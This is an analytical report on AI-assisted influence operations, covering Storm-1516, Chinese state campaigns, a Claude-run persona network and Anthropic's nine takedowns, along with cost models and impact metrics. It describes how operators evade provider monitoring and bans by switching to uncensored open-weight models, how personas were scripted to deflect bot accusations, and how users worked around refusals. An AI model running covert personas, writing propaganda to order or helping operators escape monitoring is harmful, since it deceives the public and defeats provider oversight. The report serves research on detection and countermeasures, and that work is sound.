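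The operators put a lot of work into reaching this audience, mostly by conventional methods. The SGDSN report describes deepfakes, as well as videos in which amateur actors play whistleblowers, often with accents that don't fit the role. In 45 of the 77 operations, a throwaway social media account published the story first. In at least half, a foreign news outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East, then ran an article about the story to give it a respectable source. Pro-Russian influencers spread it afterwards. Some of this distribution is paid. An American X account received $100 for posting a video that claimed Haitians were voting illegally, and *The South African* admitted that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros to run an article.

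### The scale argument

People who worry about AI-assisted propaganda often reason from volume. Most posts fail, but an operator who can afford far more of them should have more successes:

expected breakouts = items published × chance that each item breaks out

Suppose a site publishes 10,000 articles a year and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, or spreading beyond the site's own circle. The site can expect one breakout a year. If AI multiplies its output by 2.4, as at DCWeekly, it publishes 24,000 articles and can expect 2.4 breakouts. If the articles succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one breakout rises from about 63% to 91%. The one in 10,000 chance is an assumption, but the expected number of breakouts is still multiplied by 2.4 whatever the chance is. An operator can ignore thousands of failures if a few articles succeed, so low average engagement doesn't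 refute the argument.

But the chance per article may fall as output grows. Suppose people read the site's 10,000 articles a total of 50,000 times a year, and one reading in 50,000 leads someone to bring a story to a wider public. That again makes one expected breakout a year. If the site publishes 24,000 articles for the same readers, who have no more time than before, there are still 50,000 readings and one expected breakout. Each article is now read about twice instead of five times, so its chance of breaking out drops from one in 10,000 to one in 24,000, which cancels out the increase in output.

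Articles on one site also tend to succeed or fail together. If there is a 10% chance that anyone with a large following will look at the site this year, the chance of a breakout cannot exceed 10%, however many articles the site publishes. OpenAI's argument about distribution consists of these two objections.

A third problem at DCWeekly was that a rewritten Fox News report had almost no chance of breaking out, because it contained nothing that readers couldn't find elsewhere. The stories that broke out were the invented ones. There were only a dozen or so, and the sum should count those instead of the rewrites. AI may still have made each invented story more likely to break out, since a reporter or politician who checked the source would have found a busy news site. The survey offers little support for this, as participants found the site no more credible with AI articles than with copied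 ones, but they judged it from a single article rather than the whole site.

The network's later sites show a similar pattern. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried one of the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. Because text costs little to produce, the operators can keep plausible websites ready for when they need one. That is useful to them, but much less alarming than if all 35 sites had readers.

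More output does bring more readers when it reaches new audiences, as the sites the network added in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025 could do. Chatbots and search engines may be another audience. They collect text automatically, so the limit on human attention doesn't apply to them, and a claim that appears on many sites can look well supported. Dougan said in January 2025 that influencing AI models was one of his aims. Recorded Future takes the risk seriously but has no figures on how often the method works.

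### What AI saves a propagandist

DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the Internet Research Agency's output during the 2016 American election at almost 1,000 items a week, from a team of 400. The agency's staff had to write posts and build personas, which takes longer than copying articles, but the comparison shows how much easier it has become to publish at high volume.

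Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the savings for short social media posts. A writer who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts in that time costs w/L per post. If the writer reviews AI drafts instead, the work goes α times faster, but each draft has a price, IC, and only a share p of the drafts are good enough to use. AI saves money when:

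(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

| Input | Range | Where Musser got it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage (w) | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour | Job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms |
| Posts written per hour (L) | 5 to 25 | The same reports |
| Gain in speed from reviewing drafts (α) | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers who use AI |
| Price of a draft (IC) | $0.0006 to $0.024 | AI companies' prices in 2023, with a margin for private models |
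| Cost of a ban | Half an hour's to two hours' wages | Musser's own estimate, "perhaps generously" high |

At the midpoints of these ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36 cents. Checking an AI draft costs 6 cents in wages, and generating it costs about 1 cent. If three in four drafts are usable, a finished post costs about 9 cents.

Musser repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random values from the ranges. On average, AI became worthwhile once a quarter of its drafts were usable. When three-quarters were usable, it saved about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments do run campaigns on this scale. Musser estimated from Twitter's data that networks tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

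Writing is only part of an influence operation's budget, and Musser says that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than producing their posts. Storm-1516's payments suggest that distribution also costs more than writing. The operation paid $100 for one post on a popular X account, enough to buy about 270 posts from a human writer or more than 1,000 from a writer using AI. AI saves some money for operators who already have accounts and influencers, but anyone without them still has to pay for them.

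### What monitoring costs an operator

Musser used the same model to estimate how much a provider can raise an operator's costs by finding and banning its accounts. The estimate assumes that a banned operator needs between half an hour and two hours to resume work, at an average cost of $6.84. If human writers were the only alternative, the provider would need about a 4% chance of catching the operator at each draft, or about one ban every 25 drafts, to make AI not worth using.

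An open-weight alternative limits how much money an operator can lose to bans, because the operator will switch models once that becomes cheaper. If 75% of a monitored model's drafts are usable and 70% of an open-weight model's are, the operator needs 1.33 drafts per finished post with the first and 1.43 with the second. At 7 cents a draft, the open-weight model costs about 0.7 cents more per post, or about $67,000 over 10 million posts. That is the most the provider can make the operator lose, however good its detection gets.

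Musser's own estimate for this case is much higher, at $740,000. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, or with its statement that the limit is below $250,000 when an open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one. Even at $740,000, the alternative model removes about three quarters of the cost that monitoring could otherwise impose.

These estimates are three years old. OpenAI then charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for GPT-4, and text of that quality now costs a small fraction of that. But in Musser's model, even free drafts would only lower the cost of a finished post from 9 cents to 8, because most of the money goes to the person who checks the drafts. Operators save much more if they stop checking, because a post then costs only as much as its draft.

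Open-weight models have changed the calculation more. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 to bring an open-weight model up to the standard of the free version of ChatGPT and recovers the money after roughly 250,000 posts. Better models are now free to download, and other developers publish versions with the refusals removed, so an operator may need little beyond the hardware.

### Which model wrote Storm-1516's French articles?

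Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined Storm-1516, which seems to have made both changes. They collected 2,646 French articles, dated from December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 of its fake news sites. The sites were disappearing as researchers exposed them, so the collection includes only articles that were still online. They compared these with 2,385 articles from SIPA Ouest-France, a French newspaper group. The Storm-1516 articles were vaguer and more negative than the newspaper articles, and contained about a third as much quotation. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

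The clearest sign of AI writing is text that the operators forgot to delete, which appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, there were comments about the model's task, such as a note that the original story did not mention President Emmanuel Macron. There were claims of identity in 81 articles, often that of an expert with over 30 years of experience, and stray English in 42.

One article about Jeffrey Epstein appeared online with the model's entire checklist of its instructions. According to the checklist, the model had condemned Macron and Zelensky, removed all references to other media and described Vladimir Putin in positive terms. It listed the instruction to dwell on France's economic problems as not applicable, because the source had not mentioned the French economy, but noted that the model had added some criticism of the global economy.

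Icard and colleagues found these passages with another AI model and did not test its accuracy against human readers, so the counts are approximate. The checklist alone still shows that an AI model wrote at least some of the articles to order. It also suggests that nobody read the article containing it before it went online, so Musser's cost for unchecked text may fit these sites better than the cost with a reviewer.

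Identifying the model is harder. Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that the network ran uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on its own servers. A February 2025 article included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to that of one Llama 3 version. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that no good models existed for promoting Russian news and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In an interview with French television, he showed a script that runs models locally.

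Icard and colleagues checked this with RAIDAR, a method based on language models' tendency to change AI-written text less than human-written text when they rewrite it. If Llama 3 had written the propaganda, Llama 3 models should change it less than they change newspaper articles. The researchers had seven models rewrite both collections and counted the edits. All three Llama 3 models changed the propaganda less, but so did Mistral and its relative Zephyr, which nobody had suspected, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the newspaper articles.

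So the test result is consistent with Llama 3 but does not distinguish it from Mistral. The two collections also differ in more than authorship. For instance, the newspaper articles contain far more quotations, which a model might treat differently from other text when rewriting. The case for Llama 3 depends mainly on Dougan's statements and the traces Recorded Future found.

Running a private model may have made the operators easier to catch. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of the leftover text. That can't explain all of it, since DCWeekly published similar notes in 2023, when it was apparently using OpenAI's model.

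### China's "cyber special operations"

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused to help plan, was part of a wider program that the user called "cyber special operations". The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. OpenAI said the reports also described teams systematically using AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and write content, mostly with open-weight models they ran themselves. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the group probably used another model to prepare the Takaichi campaign.

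The reports also contain a real success rate, unlike the invented one in the scale argument. One unit claimed to have made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. If that rate held, 2.4 times as many posts would produce fewer than 360 that passed that mark. But 300 shares is far short of a breakout, and a program with thousands of fake accounts could have supplied many of those shares itself.

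Some of the program's work did not need an audience. Its operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then to have filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account, though it could not establish why. The user wrote that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up.

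OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone who still measures China's operations "by likes and retweets" is missing the point. This argument suits OpenAI, which publishes low engagement figures and wants its investigations to look worthwhile. It is still right about harassment, because a threat only has to reach the person it is meant to frighten. But it is a poor reason to treat the Takaichi campaign as important, since that campaign was meant to turn the Japanese public against a politician and hardly reached anyone.

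### Displacement

DCWeekly apparently used an OpenAI model in 2023, and by 2025 its successors were running models that no company could monitor. This looks like displacement, though a ban may not have caused it. Dougan complained that Western models have a Western bias, so the operators may have left because the models would not write what they wanted. Either way, the provider can no longer see or interrupt the work. The Takaichi campaign is a clearer case of displacement, since the operators went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

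Many operators still use Claude and ChatGPT, however. Anthropic was still finding influence operations on Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and in June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One of these groups ran the campaign against American tariffs. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the group wrote its prompts in Chinese and hid its location with VPNs. It used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons, edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. The group went to the trouble of using an American model even though capable Chinese ones were available.

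OpenAI notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. The Chinese police user had access to local models but still used ChatGPT to polish the reports that revealed the program.

Musser anticipated that some operators would be "sticky" and keep using a familiar model even when a cheaper one existed. Propagandists, for example, were slow to adopt deepfakes until the tools became easy to use. An operator who fails with one model may not try another. If many operators behave this way, monitoring stops more activity than the cost model implies.

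Operators may be staying on monitored models because bans are only a minor setback. If a ban costs about $7 in lost time, an operator who gets caught now and then has little reason to leave. The number who stay therefore doesn't show that bans deter anyone, or what share of operators have moved, since providers can count only the ones who stayed. Storm-1516's private models came to light because the operators published their mistakes and Dougan talked publicly about the models. A more careful group could have switched unnoticed.

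Stricter enforcement could push more operations onto models that AI companies can't monitor. In Musser's model, once bans become costly enough, operators do better by switching to a private model. Large operations gain the most from switching because they spread the cost of a private model over more posts. Small or careless operators would stay and keep getting caught. A provider that made bans more costly might then see fewer operations on its service, partly because the largest had switched to models it couldn't monitor.

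## A hired network of personas and what the Breakout Scale misses

Most of the operations that OpenAI exposed tried to reach a large audience and failed. In April 2025, Anthropic described a network of more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook that a commercial operator ran with Claude for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona, an invented person with fixed political views. None of the network's content went viral, but the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic concluded that the operator preferred long-term contact with these users to wide attention.

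### How the network worked

The operator's software sent Claude other users' posts and had it decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each one, based on the client's political goals. When Claude chose to comment, it wrote the comment in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, gives more details from Anthropic's full report. The software kept a structured file on each persona, covering its traits, its past interactions and the themes it was supposed to push. These files kept the personas consistent across platforms and let the operator update many of them at once. Personas were instructed to reply with humor or sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

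Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. The network promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation. It also targeted Europeans with messages about energy security and Iranians with messages about cultural identity. It supported Albanian political figures and promoted politicians and development projects in Kenya. Most of the views it expressed were moderate. The campaigns resembled the work of states, but Anthropic could not confirm who was behind them.

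AI played a larger role here than in High Five, the Philippine marketing campaign whose staff mostly used ChatGPT to write comments. Musser had pointed out that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts, and this operator had automated part of that maintenance.

The figure of tens of thousands describes what the personas did. If a persona liked a stranger's post and the stranger never noticed, that could count as engaging with a real account. A reply from the stranger would be authentic engagement, but Anthropic gives no figure for replies. If the total was 30,000, each persona engaged with about 300 people, who might all have become acquaintances or might all have ignored its likes. The figure also leaves out anyone who read a persona's comment under somebody else's post, so the network's reach could have been much larger or smaller.

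### Why the network scores low

Under Nimmo's rules, a network active on two platforms with no known spread belongs in Category Two. Spamouflage Dragon, which drew reactions only from its own accounts, is in the same category. The hired personas approached real people, but contact without spread does not raise a score.

Nimmo reasoned that content that stays in its first community may reinforce existing beliefs there but has little opportunity to convert anyone elsewhere. Some clients, however, only want to reach that first community. A politician who wants support from Kenyan Facebook users gains nothing if the posts also reach Albania. The scale also doesn't measure how long a relationship lasts, so a persona that has chatted with the same 40 people for a year could get the same score as a spam account that appeared yesterday.

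Propagandists infiltrated communities long before they had language models. The Internet Research Agency targeted the Black Lives Matter movement on several platforms from 2015 on. Some of its personas later broke out into the press. One of them, Jenna Abrams, was the subject of a short article about a tweet on Kim Kardashian, and in January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two of the agency's other accounts in a story about Starbucks hiring refugees. A believable persona can therefore be valuable to an operator well before its posts spread measurably.

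These examples also count against a large unseen effect. If the personas had won many people over, some of those people would probably have repeated the message to others, and investigators could have traced it. The absence of any known breakout is weak evidence that the network changed few minds, because people may agree with a comment and never mention it to anyone.

### Conversations, communities and models

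In response to the case, Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships, alongside the Breakout Scale. Anthropic has some self-interest in such measures because the network it caught had no viral reach, but the scale does miss relationship-building.

A 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, takes up the suggestion. It describes the scale as appropriate for operations that need to go viral and proposes a framework that also covers three other routes to influence.

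The Breakout Scale misses conversations between an individual and an AI. A chatbot that argues with a voter in private leaves no public post to trace, so even a thousand such conversations would not register on the scale. The scale also misses community integration, of which the hired personas are the obvious example. An investigator could look for integration in repeated replies from the same people or in invitations to closed groups.

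The framework also covers "information inherent to models", which seems to mean whatever a model has absorbed and passes on in its answers. Dougan, of the Storm-1516 sites, hoped to use this route. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a system for simulating influence campaigns, similarly distinguishes content people come across in feeds and searches from content machines collect. To establish an effect by this route, investigators would have to show that a chatbot repeats an operation's claims and that its users believe them.

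The toolkit paper applies its framework to cases that the Breakout Scale handles poorly and reports that the framework can measure their impact accurately. Testing that claim would require comparing the framework's scores with an independent estimate of how many people an operation influenced. Without one, a higher score for the persona network would only reflect the decision to give relationships more weight. The three additions are more useful as a list of places to look for an effect than as a measure of its size.

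### An index that gives points for using AI

EU DisinfoLab, a European organization that studies disinformation, has a more detailed measure called the Impact-Risk Index. It was designed in 2022 for individual hoaxes, as a complement to the Breakout Scale, and Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) updated it to account for AI. The user gives points on eight indicators, divides the points for each by that indicator's maximum, and averages the results to get a score between 0 and 1. A score up to 0.25 is low, up to 0.5 moderate and up to 0.75 high, and anything higher is "alarming".

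An invented example shows the effect of the update. A coordinated network posts a message on X and Facebook in several languages, with pictures. The message gets no views, reactions or press coverage, and it contains no call to action. The table compares a version made entirely by human staff with one in which AI runs the personas, writes live replies, translates the text and makes photorealistic pictures.

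| Indicator | Maximum points | Human staff | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and reactions | 4 | 0 | 1, for AI-generated replies |
| Views | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Platforms and coordination | 4 | 1 | 2, with one for AI-run accounts |
| Languages | 2 | 1 | 2, for AI translation |
| Mainstream media | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who spreads it | 3 | 0 | 1, for undisclosed AI personas |
| Formats | 2 | 1 | 2, for photorealistic AI pictures |
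| Call to action | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final score** | **1** | **0.16 (low)** | **0.39 (moderate)** |

Nobody saw either message, yet the AI version scores more than twice as high. Miguel Serrano and colleagues add a point for undisclosed AI personas because, they argue, people are more likely to believe and engage with a source they think is human. But people also mistake a paid troll's fake account for a sincere person, and that account gets no extra point. If AI personas do attract more engagement, the index already counts the additional shares and reactions.

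Giving an operation extra points for using AI may be reasonable in a warning system, since it directs investigators to operations that could grow quickly. But the index then cannot be used to test whether AI increases an operation's impact, because using AI itself raises the score.

### Influence as a difference in behavior

The index and the Breakout Scale both estimate what an operation might achieve. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, which compares six frameworks, calls this potential impact. Effective impact means that the operation changed people's attitudes or led them to act, and establishing it often requires research on human subjects. The paper finds that most frameworks do not clearly distinguish the two.

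Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026), in *Maps Without Destinations*, a paper for the French business school SKEMA's think tank, accept only the second kind as influence, and only if it appears in behavior:

influence = what people do after exposure − what they would have done without it

Suppose 52% of the Kenyans whom the personas contacted voted for the client's candidate, and 51% of the same people would have done so without the contact. The personas' influence is one percentage point, whether their posts had a million views or a hundred. Nobody can observe the 51%, which is called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, ideally from similar people whom the personas did not contact.

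Langlois-Berthelot and Janin consider views very weak evidence because a viewer has to pass through six stages before acting on a message. The viewer has to pay attention, find the message credible, feel that it fits their identity, feel that people like them agree, be able to act, and be willing to accept the downsides of acting. If half of the remaining viewers dropped out at each stage, fewer than 2% would act.

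Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite two studies that seem to point in opposite directions. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had an average effect close to zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. But an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections found that messages could affect whether people voted, particularly when the influence came through friends. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin explain the difference by arguing that mass campaigns mostly reach people who are far from changing their behavior. A message from a trusted contact may reach fewer people but move some who were already close to acting.

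This is the best theoretical case that the hired network had influence, since its personas were trying to become trusted contacts. They may not have succeeded. The Facebook experiment involved people's existing friends, and a stranger in the comments starts with much less influence.

The counterfactual standard can lower a score as well as raise it. The Houston rallies count as Category Six and also pass Langlois-Berthelot and Janin's test, since they would not have happened without the Internet Research Agency. But their measured effect was that about 70 people spent part of a day at a demonstration.

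A stricter definition does not make measurement easier, and it excludes changes of opinion that never affect behavior, even though a client may well pay for them. When there is no comparison group, Langlois-Berthelot and Janin recommend a synthetic population, a model of how the audience would probably have behaved without the campaign. Analysts have to state their assumptions to build one, but the results depend on how persuadable the simulated people are. *IO Factory*, which uses AI models to measure results in its simulations, warns that these judges are "not ground truth" and recommends checking them against human annotations. A simulation can help analysts decide what to look for in the persona network's records, but it cannot show that the network persuaded anyone.

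### How large a hidden effect could be

Critics of the Breakout Scale are right that a low score doesn't rule out an effect. Anthropic's figures are equally consistent with a network that gradually won people over and one that had no influence on the strangers it contacted.

Better data could reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. Suppose one of the campaigns contacted 5,000 people, and researchers compared them with 5,000 similar people it had not contacted. If about half of each group would support the client's position anyway, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 percentage points, or 140 people, at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 people in each group, which may be more than the whole network contacted.

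So even researchers with complete records could miss a small effect, but it would involve few of the people the personas approached directly. It would matter in a very close election, or if the people affected were journalists or officials. Bystanders who read the comments could add to the total, and only the platforms could estimate their number.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes harmful outcomes from "process harm", the wrong of trying to subvert someone's deliberation, which is present even if the attempt fails. An operator who has machines pose as sympathetic neighbors arguably does this to everyone they approach. That is a good reason to ban such a network once a provider has found it, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on finding the next one, because it applies equally to effective and ineffective operations.

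### Who has the data

No single organization holds everything that a proper study would need.

| Holder | Relevant data |
|---|---|
| AI company | Persona files, instructions, and each decision to comment, like, share or ignore |
| Social media platforms | Who saw the comments, who replied or followed, and what those people did later |
| Operator and clients | What the campaign was meant to achieve, and any results they recorded |
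| The people contacted | What they believed before and after, if researchers ask them |

The decisions to ignore a post could be especially useful, because the users who wrote those posts are a possible comparison group. Claude examined their posts too, so they had probably written about similar subjects at a similar time, but the personas left them alone. The comparison would be imperfect because Claude chose according to the clients' political aims, and the people it passed over may have had different views from the start. Researchers would have to compare users whose earlier posts were alike.

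Anthropic could supply the list of decisions, but only X and Facebook could show what users did next. Tech Policy Press raised a similar point about OpenAI's first report, asking how the company could be confident that operations on X, Telegram, Facebook and other sites had found no substantial audience. The same doubt applies to any suspicion that an operation secretly succeeded.

Outside researchers have little access to either set of records. In a survey by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, some respondents complained of limited access to data, and one said the European Union's privacy law was a barrier to sharing it. The privacy concern is legitimate because the study would link individuals' political contacts to their later behavior. A platform could avoid releasing personal data by making the comparison itself and publishing only the totals, but outsiders would then have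 to trust its analysis.

Researchers can use public posts to look for AI personas and see who answers them, but they can't see private messages or silent readers this way. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested eight AI personas on 180 debate topics and found that they were excessively consistent, which could give them away. It recommends following accounts through whole conversations and checking how stable their views are and how often they post. These checks could help researchers find personas, though the experiment used only short English replies in a single debate format.

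The ban on the network allows another comparison. If the personas fell silent when the operator lost access to Claude, X and Facebook could check whether the people the personas had cultivated began to post, follow or share differently from similar users. A change would be evidence that the network had influenced them and that the ban had stopped it. The platforms could also see whether the personas carried on with another model. EU DisinfoLab's comparison identifies the effect of countermeasures as a major gap in existing frameworks. That effect is the more important thing to measure for a provider deciding whether detection is worth the cost.

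## Anthropic's nine operations of December 2025 to August 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations, in addition to the persona network, that it had found on Claude and stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that most of these operations drew little or no authentic engagement, but Anthropic had said this of most of the content it found, not most of the operations. One operation, run by a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles that hardly anyone visibly reacted to, while another mainly wrote scripts for a radio station. Most of the content could therefore have gone unread even if a few of the operations had large audiences.

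| Operation | Who ran it | Use of Claude | Distribution | Category | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Politology, a Russian influence organization | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Radio Lengo Songo, Telegram, local news outlets | Four | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner |
| French fake news sites | LKM Company, an advertising agency; clients unknown | Articles in about 20 languages | About 70 sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Own investigation |
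| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Voter targeting, software for fake accounts, rewritten news, false dossiers | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site, a YouTube channel | Two | Own detection |
| Russian state media | Individual staff and contractors | Articles, translations, television captions and scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT, Telegram | None given | Own detection |
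| Iranian state propaganda | Three state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Eitaa and other Iranian platforms, X, Instagram, Telegram | Three | Own investigation |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One supporter of the Awami League, a party out of power | Invented headlines and stories, image prompts | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | Three | Own investigation |
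| Iranian exile network | People aligned with the opposition group MEK, some of them on its media staff | Impersonation of an activist, profiles of people in Iran, articles | Television, satellite and shortwave radio, Instagram, Telegram, X | Two | Own investigation |
| Kenyan tweets | One marketer; client unknown | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers | One | Tip from OpenAI |
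| Emirati campaign | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, UN testimony, files on lawmakers and journalists | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a copied human-rights group | Three | Own investigation |

Anthropic found seven of the nine without outside help, but it needed a tip to find the one it rated highest.

### A radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on 98.9 FM in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set it up in 2017. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, in December 2023. Anthropic believes that the Claude user it banned was Politology's media coordinator in Bangui.

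The user gave Claude a topic and talking points, which usually favored Russia and the Central African government and attacked France. Claude turned them into briefings, scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. It also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", wrote rules for scoring their articles, and recommended whom to keep or fire. To get the material onto the national broadcaster as well, the operators offered places on a Russian state training program for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

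Anthropic put the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast its content daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic did not estimate how many people were listening, but two surveys allow a rough estimate. Fondation Hirondelle (2024), a Swiss media foundation, surveyed 4,705 people in and around Bangui and nine other towns in 2022 and 2024. Three quarters of them listened to the radio every day, but few chose this station. *Why trust the media?* (Botzenhardt, Cardinaux and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same surveys, reports that Radio Ndeke Luka had 56% of the radio audience. Radio Lengo Songo, the Russian-sponsored station, is not among the six stations listed, which means it had less than 2.2%. Fewer than 3% of people named it as the station they trusted most.

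Fondation Hirondelle puts Radio Ndeke Luka's audience at 2.4 million. If the number of listeners is proportional to audience share, Radio Lengo Songo had fewer than about 95,000. The estimate is crude because audience share may not reflect the number of occasional listeners, and the surveys predate the period Anthropic covers. Fondation Hirondelle also created Radio Ndeke Luka and has an interest in showing its popularity. Still, even 95,000 would be a small audience for the highest-rated operation of the nine. Stop News had about 255,000 views on YouTube and stayed in Category Two, although a daily listener hears much more of an operation's material than someone who watches one video. The operation could have reached several times as many people through the national broadcaster's radio station, which had 7.8% of the audience, but Anthropic does not say how much of the material the station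 aired.

Politology's own figures are far higher. In leaked documents from 2024, it claimed that a campaign of 20 publications had reached 2.6 to 2.7 million people, more than listen to the country's most popular station. Some of the people it counted may have lived elsewhere in Africa, since Politology also placed articles in regional media. Politology also had an obvious reason to exaggerate to whoever was paying it.

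The station could reach its listeners without AI. Politology budgeted $1,525,105 for influence in the country from January to October 2024, or about $150,000 a month. It apparently paid for 39 articles about a single case, an average of $583 each. *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic*, published by PPLAAF, a group that protects African whistleblowers, describes a former insider who paid other journalists about $15 to spread stories in local papers. Claude made the scripts cheaper and took over some of the management. After Anthropic closed the account, the operators still had their transmitter, staff and money.

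The station could do serious harm with a small audience. The 39 articles were about Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organization, whom Wagner men seized in May 2024. Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph three days later and called him an American spy. He spent almost two years in detention. The coverage gave the public a justification for an arrest that had already happened. The user later asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. If the refusal kept even one name off the air, it may have prevented more harm than the ban did.

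### Seventy fake news sites

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. It registered them within ten weeks in mid-2025, credited the articles to invented journalists and gave each site a matching X account. Its software prompted Claude for articles in a fixed format, including links to other pages of the site, so that it could publish them automatically. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real news reports. Sometimes it turned one report into versions with opposite slants for different countries, because the network's politics depended on who was paying.

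Anthropic found signs that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, but only 318 of the 8,913 articles (under 4%) were about the country. The Congolese page was the most popular in the network's first weeks, when most of the accounts following the network were fake personas with ties to Congo.

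The sites averaged only about 127 articles each, a number DCWeekly published in less than two days. The network was on several platforms, and Anthropic saw no spread beyond the network's own accounts, so Category Two is the right rating.

The network had at least four months to build an audience, since most of its fake accounts date from June and July 2025 and Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped from December onward. In that time the network published thousands of articles and got hardly any visible response. Anthropic says that it stopped the network before it could build an authentic audience, but it looks more likely that the network failed to attract one than that it ran out of time.

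Visible engagement may undercount readers, though. LKM designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and someone who finds an article through a search can read it to the end without leaving a like or comment. Search engines and the company hosting the sites could count these visits, but Anthropic could not.

### Fifty tweets at a time

The Kenyan operation was much simpler. One person gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags and asked for exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Often the user already had 50 drafts and only wanted Claude to make them sound more natural. The user also advertised shops this way, with a link in every fifth tweet.

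Anthropic saw no sign that the tweets had spread outside the network, which is enough to put the operation in Category One, as it did. It also concluded that the operation had failed to reach or influence any real people, but it cannot know that, because people may have read the tweets without responding. The network included local influencers, and Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay influencers to promote political messages, which they do because real people follow influencers.

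OpenAI's tip concerned offenders who kept returning to its service. Anthropic then investigated suspected fake campaigns in Kenya and found this user on Claude. The case suggests that blocked operators try other providers, and that providers can follow them by sharing leads. The two companies' cooperation stopped the operation, but it was the lowest-rated of the nine.

### What the ratings are based on

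Anthropic had very little direct evidence about audiences.

| Operation | Category | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Four | Daily broadcasts and coverage by local outlets; no listener figures |
| French fake news sites | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Malaysian election platform | Two | Figures in the millions on the operator's own dashboard, which Anthropic could not verify |
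| Russian state media | None given | About 2,090 views for one Telegram post; at least one item went on air |
| Iranian state propaganda | Three | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried the content |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Three | Matching videos on several channels; no sign of a wider audience |
| Iranian exile network | Two | No engagement that Anthropic could confirm |
| Kenyan tweets | One | No sign of spread outside the network |
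| Emirati campaign | Three | Activity on several platforms; no confirmed public attention |

Only the figure of 2,090 views in the table comes from a platform rather than an operator. It is for the case that Anthropic did not rate.

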